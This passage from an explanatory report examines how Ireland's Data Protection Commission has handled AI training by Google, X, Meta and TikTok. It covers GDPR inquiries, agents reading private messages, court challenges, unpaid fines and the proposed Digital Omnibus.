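Whether Google had to carry out a data protection impact assessment depends on whether the processing was high-risk. The GDPR mentions new technologies in particular, so it is hard to argue that training a large model on personal data is not high-risk. A decision that an assessment was necessary would set a useful precedent for later models. But the inquiry, as announced, does not cover whether Google had a legal basis for the training.

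No outcome is publicly known. The Data Protection Commission did not list the case among the large cross-border inquiries that it concluded in 2025 or that reached a key stage that year.

The DPC opened its broader inquiry into X on its own initiative in April 2025, seven months after the court case ended. It is examining whether X's use of European users' public posts to train generative AI, in particular the Grok models, was lawful and whether X was open about it. The inquiry also covers purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. People wrote their posts for other people to read on a social network, so X will have to explain how training a model is compatible with that purpose.

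Even this inquiry covers only part of Grok's training data. The Data Protection Commission (2025) noted that the models learned from a wide variety of data, but it limited its questions to the posts that X's Irish company controlled, leaving out data that xAI obtained elsewhere.

X had answered several rounds of questions by the end of 2025, but the DPC was still gathering information and had not reached a draft decision. No later stage is publicly known. When the inquiry opened, GDN Online reported that the DPC had fined the company only once, €450,000 in 2020, when X was called Twitter.

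The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced another inquiry into X on 17 February 2026, over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently created with Grok without those people's consent. According to The Journal, the inquiry covers lawful processing, data protection by design and impact assessments. It concerns what Grok produces, not how xAI trained it, and the DPC has not announced a result.

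### AI agents and private messages

In late 2026 the DPC shifted its attention from public posts to private messages. An AI agent that can read someone's email may have access to years of correspondence, and a developer could use what the agent collects to train its next model.

EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, relaying a 17 November POLITICO report, said that X had trained AI models on material about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. The DPC called this a serious concern, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice at the DPC's request. The suspension leaves open whether X will resume.

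On 4 December, the DPC said in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on data that agents or similar tools extracted from private message services. After talks with the DPC, they gave "clear commitments" not to do so. The DPC did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether X was one of them.

The DPC was much firmer here than it had been with Meta and LinkedIn. It said outright that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR and called it "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users". The difference makes sense because people who post publicly on Facebook can at least receive a notice and fill in an objection form. Someone who emails a friend probably doesn't know that the friend has connected an agent to the inbox, so an opt-out for the agent's user doesn't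 protect the person who wrote the email.

The commitments on sensitive data are weaker. Several companies agreed not to train on special categories of data, such as health data, but the DPC was still in talks on this. The DPC says companies may not train on such data unless they comply fully with the GDPR, though what full compliance requires is open to argument.

The DPC's statement on private messages is a legal position, not a finding against any company. A developer that disagreed could still contest it, and one that broke its commitments would not be breaching a formal order. The DPC said it would work to ensure the companies keep their commitments and would take further action if necessary. To impose a binding ban, it would still have to complete an inquiry or go back to the High Court. Outsiders will also find it hard to check compliance because they don't know which companies made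 commitments or exactly what they agreed to.

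## Has concentrating oversight in one authority worked?

Having one lead authority has made it easier to change AI products across the whole EU, but the Data Protection Commission is not known to have issued a final decision on whether the training behind them is lawful. It concluded four large-scale inquiries in 2025, one into TikTok and three into Irish public bodies, and none concerned AI training.

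### The case for one regulator

The main advantage for a company is explaining a planned product once, to officials who already know its earlier products. The DPC has organised itself around this work. Its senior staff in 2025 included the heds of three teams for large-scale inquiries, two for consultation and supervision, and one for technology. An authority that received a handful of complaints about Meta each year could hardly justify building the same expertise.

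Users can benefit too. When the DPC persuaded Meta to improve its objection form, people in small countries got the same form as people in Germany or France. The DPC also got its changes from Meta and LinkedIn before training began, which matters because it is hard to remove someone's data from a model already trained on it. Italy's authority, by contrast, acted against OpenAI four months after ChatGPT was released.

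The DPC says innovation and regulation "can and must co-exist", and that it directs its resources where they help the most people. It also stresses that it consults other European authorities.

These are good arguments for having one regulator, but weaker ones for choosing the regulator in the country where the companies have their offices, since an EU body could also build up expertise and negotiate for everyone. The EU chose that model for general-purpose AI under the AI Act.

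### Delay, private talks and independence

The best-known figure used against the DPC dates from September 2021, when the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, reported in *Europe's Enforcement Paralysis* that 98% of the major cross-border cases sent to Ireland were unresolved. The following year, the DPC reported that it had concluded about two-thirds of the cross-border complaints it had handled as lead authority. Both figures can be right, because the ICCL looked for decisions in major cases, while the DPC counted every complaint it had closed, including amicable settlements.

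The DPC has since decided many large cases. It fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023 over transfers of data to the United States and LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 over targeted advertising. By the end of 2025, its fines since May 2018 totalled €4.04 billion. The DPC doesn't deserve all the credit for that total, because it had not proposed any fine in the Meta transfers case. The other authorities, voting through the European Data Protection Board, required one.

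The complaint about delay still holds for AI. More than two years after the DPC opened its inquiry into Google's PaLM 2, no result is publicly known.

noyb has a different objection, which is that the DPC negotiates when it should be deciding. In August 2024 noyb filed complaints against X in nine countries. It argued that the DPC was discussing safeguards with X instead of asking whether X could use people's posts without their consent at all. The DPC defends talks as a way to change products before launch, and it later opened an inquiry into X as well.

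That is a reasonable defence of talking to companies first, but it does less to justify keeping the documents private. Outsiders see the DPC's summary of what a company changed, but not the company's risk assessment or the recommendations it rejected, so they can't tell how good an outcome the DPC negotiated.

Critics also doubt that the DPC can be independent of the Irish state, which earns a lot of tax from the companies the DPC regulates. The government sets the DPC's budget, although the GDPR requires it to respect the DPC's independence. The DPC notes that it keeps no money from fines, which go to the state. It has also imposed large fines, so it is hard to argue that it simply protects the companies.

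The appointment of Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Facebook and WhatsApp, as the third commissioner greatly intensified this dispute. She took office in October 2025. noyb said Ireland had put a Big Tech lobbyist in charge of policing Big Tech, and the ICCL complained to the European Commission that Ireland's appointment process did not protect the DPC's independence. The government replied that Sweeney had been chosen through an open competition run by the state's public appointments service. The Commission said such appointments were a matter for member states.

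Nobody has shown that Sweeney's past work has affected a decision. Meta's AI training began about five months before Sweeney's appointment, so the appointment can't explain why the DPC let the training go ahead. But people who already distrust the DPC's private talks with companies have more reason to when one of its three commissioners used to represent one of those companies.

### Staff, money and unpaid fines

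The Data Protection Commission (DPC) had a budget of €29.12 million for 2025, only about €1 million more than the year before. New cases, which include some requests for advice, rose 45% to 16,160, while the number of cases the DPC concluded rose 12% to 11,734. AI added to the work because many people now use it to write their complaints, which the DPC says makes the paperwork longer and more complex.

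About €19.4 million of the budget was for pay, or roughly €66,000 for each of the commission's 295 employees. The companies it regulates are also hiring lawyers and engineers in the same city.

The DPC has collected only a tiny share of the €4.04 billion in fines, about €20 million (0.5%) according to press reports. This is mostly because of Irish procedure. A company has 28 days to appeal against a fine. If it doesn't appeal, the DPC must still ask a court to confirm the fine before collecting it. If it does, payment waits until the litigation ends.

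Collecting a fine can take years. The DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021, and the courts have still not ruled on the merits of WhatsApp's challenge to the European Data Protection Board's binding decision behind the fine. The DPC can't be blamed for a company's right to appeal, but a fine that a company may not pay for six or seven years deters less than its size suggests.

### What happened to the TikTok order

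Orders to change or stop processing matter more to an AI developer than most fines, but court challenges can delay them too. The DPC opened its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China in September 2021, and the High Court put the resulting suspension order on hold on 13 November 2025. RTÉ reported that the court considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the damage to TikTok from a suspension almost impossible to quantify.

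On 30 April 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the DPC's appeal and kept the stay in place for the short time until the High Court ruled on TikTok's main appeal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal and continued stay on TikTok* and RTÉ.

The DPC lost, but the ruling would make it harder for an AI developer to suspend an order than it was for TikTok in November 2025. According to the law firm Matheson, a company must now show a "strong case" to suspend a regulatory decision that affects the fundamental rights of a vast number of users, while an "arguable case" is enough for decisions about specific individuals. Even a strong case doesn't guarantee a stay, and the court treated unrecoverable compliance costs as a normal cost of doing business in a regulated sector.

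The High Court ruled on the main appeal on 11 June 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026), the court upheld the DPC's findings that TikTok had broken the rules on transfers and transparency, but found two errors in how the DPC had chosen its remedy. The DPC had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and it had not explained why TikTok's Project Clover, a programme of privacy measures that includes pseudonymisation, did not justify a different approach. The court set aside the corrective orders and told the DPC to reconsider the remedy.

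The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* reports that the court left the €530 million fine in place. The transfers can continue while the DPC reviews the ban, as Newman (2026) notes in *Irish court upholds TikTok GDPR findings, orders review of data transfer measures*. That review was under way at the end of June, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026), and no new order is publicly known. More than five years after the inquiry began, the court has upheld the DPC's finding that TikTok broke the law, but the DPC has not stopped the transfers.

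This history helps explain why the DPC likes voluntary commitments. A company that has agreed to a change won't usually spend years appealing against it.

Part of the judgment could help the DPC in AI cases. The court held that the DPC could examine TikTok's assessment and find a breach because of gaps in it, without conducting its own study of Chinese law. It rejected TikTok's argument that the company only had to satisfy itself that the data were adequately protected. AI developers also have to document why their interests outweigh those of the people in their training data. If the courts apply the same reasoning there, the DPC could rule against a developer because its written case was inadequate.

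### The German challenges to Meta

The one-stop-shop limits what other data protection authorities can do, but it doesn't stop people from going to court. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2022 that national law may allow consumer groups to sue over GDPR breaches without a mandate from particular users. On 12 May 2025, the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia went to court on this basis to try to stop Meta's AI training, about two weeks before the training was due to begin.

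Meta planned to use adults' public content and their interactions with its AI. The judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, mentions profile pictures, comments, reviews and activity in public groups.

The Cologne Higher Regional Court refused the injunction on 23 May. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, it went through the three steps of legitimate interests as follows:

- Meta was pursuing a legitimate purpose by training its AI.
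- Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive option, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full.
- Meta's interest outweighed that of its users, who had known about the plan since the previous year and could object.

In its preliminary assessment, the court also saw no sign that Meta was breaking the EU Digital Markets Act's restrictions on combining data from users' profiles on different services.

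Sensitive data was the hardest part, because a public post can reveal a friend's illness without the friend's consent. The court compared Meta to a search engine, which has to act on such material once the person concerned asks. On this view, the ban on processing sensitive data did not rule out the training as a whole. The comparison is debatable, because removing a link from a search engine is far easier than removing data from a trained model.

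The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the judgment convincing, but the court made only a preliminary assessment, in less than two weeks. The judgment is final on the injunction, though either side can bring a full case.

The DPC's work probably helped Meta here, since the DPC had pressed the company to improve both notice and the chance to object. Some people also overstated the DPC's position. A summary by the Austrian legal publisher facultas (2025) says the DPC considered Meta's approach lawful and would monitor the training without taking enforcement action. But the DPC said it had not approved the training or found it compliant.

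Hamburg's data protection authority took a different view from the DPC. It opened an urgency procedure shortly before the training was due to start and gave Meta until 26 May to respond, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). It wanted to keep German users' data out of the training for at least three months. But at the Cologne hearing, Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, accepted that Meta could lawfully use content published after mid-2024. Meta had told users about its plans by then, so the remaining doubt was about older posts.

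Hamburg dropped the procedure a few days after the judgment, saying an emergency measure for Germany alone was not the right way to settle a Europe-wide disagreement. Meta began training on 27 May (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

The Dutch foundation SOMI then sought an injunction from another German court, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein, which rejected the application in August 2025 because the matter was no longer urgent enough. noyb had also sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May and warned that an injunction or a collective claim for damages could follow.

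None of these challenges stopped the training. They did show that the DPC's view is not final, because the Cologne court assessed the legal basis independently and could have ruled the other way. If it had, Meta would have faced a ban sought by a German consumer group, even though its lead regulator had chosen to monitor the training rather than stop it. But a claimant who waits for the company's final plan may have only a few weeks before training starts, and if the claimant waits longer, a court may find that the case is no longer urgent. A full trial gives a court more time, but the model will already have been trained by then.

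### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change the law that the DPC and the Cologne court applied. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. A paper from the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, describes the two proposals that matter most for AI training. Article 88c would address legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI, and a new exception would cover sensitive data.

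The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the idea of Article 88c in February 2026, provided there were safeguards, but governments rejected it in a draft of 15 April, Agence Europe (2026) reported. According to Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, new wording on 21 May suggested that AI developers may rely on legitimate interests after all. Denmark thought this was not enough, and complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that without Article 88c it was "difficult to see any real simplification" for AI.

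On 21 October, the governments agreed on a negotiating position that restored the provision as Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies could rely on legitimate interests, without consent, to develop and operate AI. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, who would have a right to object. Sensitive data could be in the training set only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if it couldn't, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

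noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and says the text assumes that a company's interest in AI automatically comes first. That seems too strong if the balancing test remains, as KIberblick says it does. But noyb is correct that people already have the right to object, so restating it gives them little new protection. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), by contrast, argues for both of the Commission's AI proposals, as part of a wider complaint that data protection authorities interpret "personal data" too broadly.

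noyb also points out that Ireland was chairing the negotiations while hosting most of the companies that would benefit. Ireland's foreign affairs and trade minister, Helen McEntee, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

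Governments disagreed for different reasons. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify any use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out AI in a law meant to apply to all technologies equally. Germany pushed for more deregulation and wanted to exempt some companies and non-profits from the GDPR altogether.

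noyb says that Germany supported the agreement, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that it voted against, along with Austria and Estonia. Given what Germany had been asking for, its vote was probably not a vote for stricter limits on AI training.

The European Parliament is still divided. One of its two lead negotiators, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, says there can be no compromises on data protection. The other, the conservative Aura Salla, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can't start negotiating with the governments until it does.

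If Article 88bis becomes law as drafted, it will be much harder to argue that AI training always needs consent. The DPC would remain the lead authority for the companies based in Dublin, and it would still have to judge whether each company needs the data it uses and has fairly balanced its interests against those of the people concerned.
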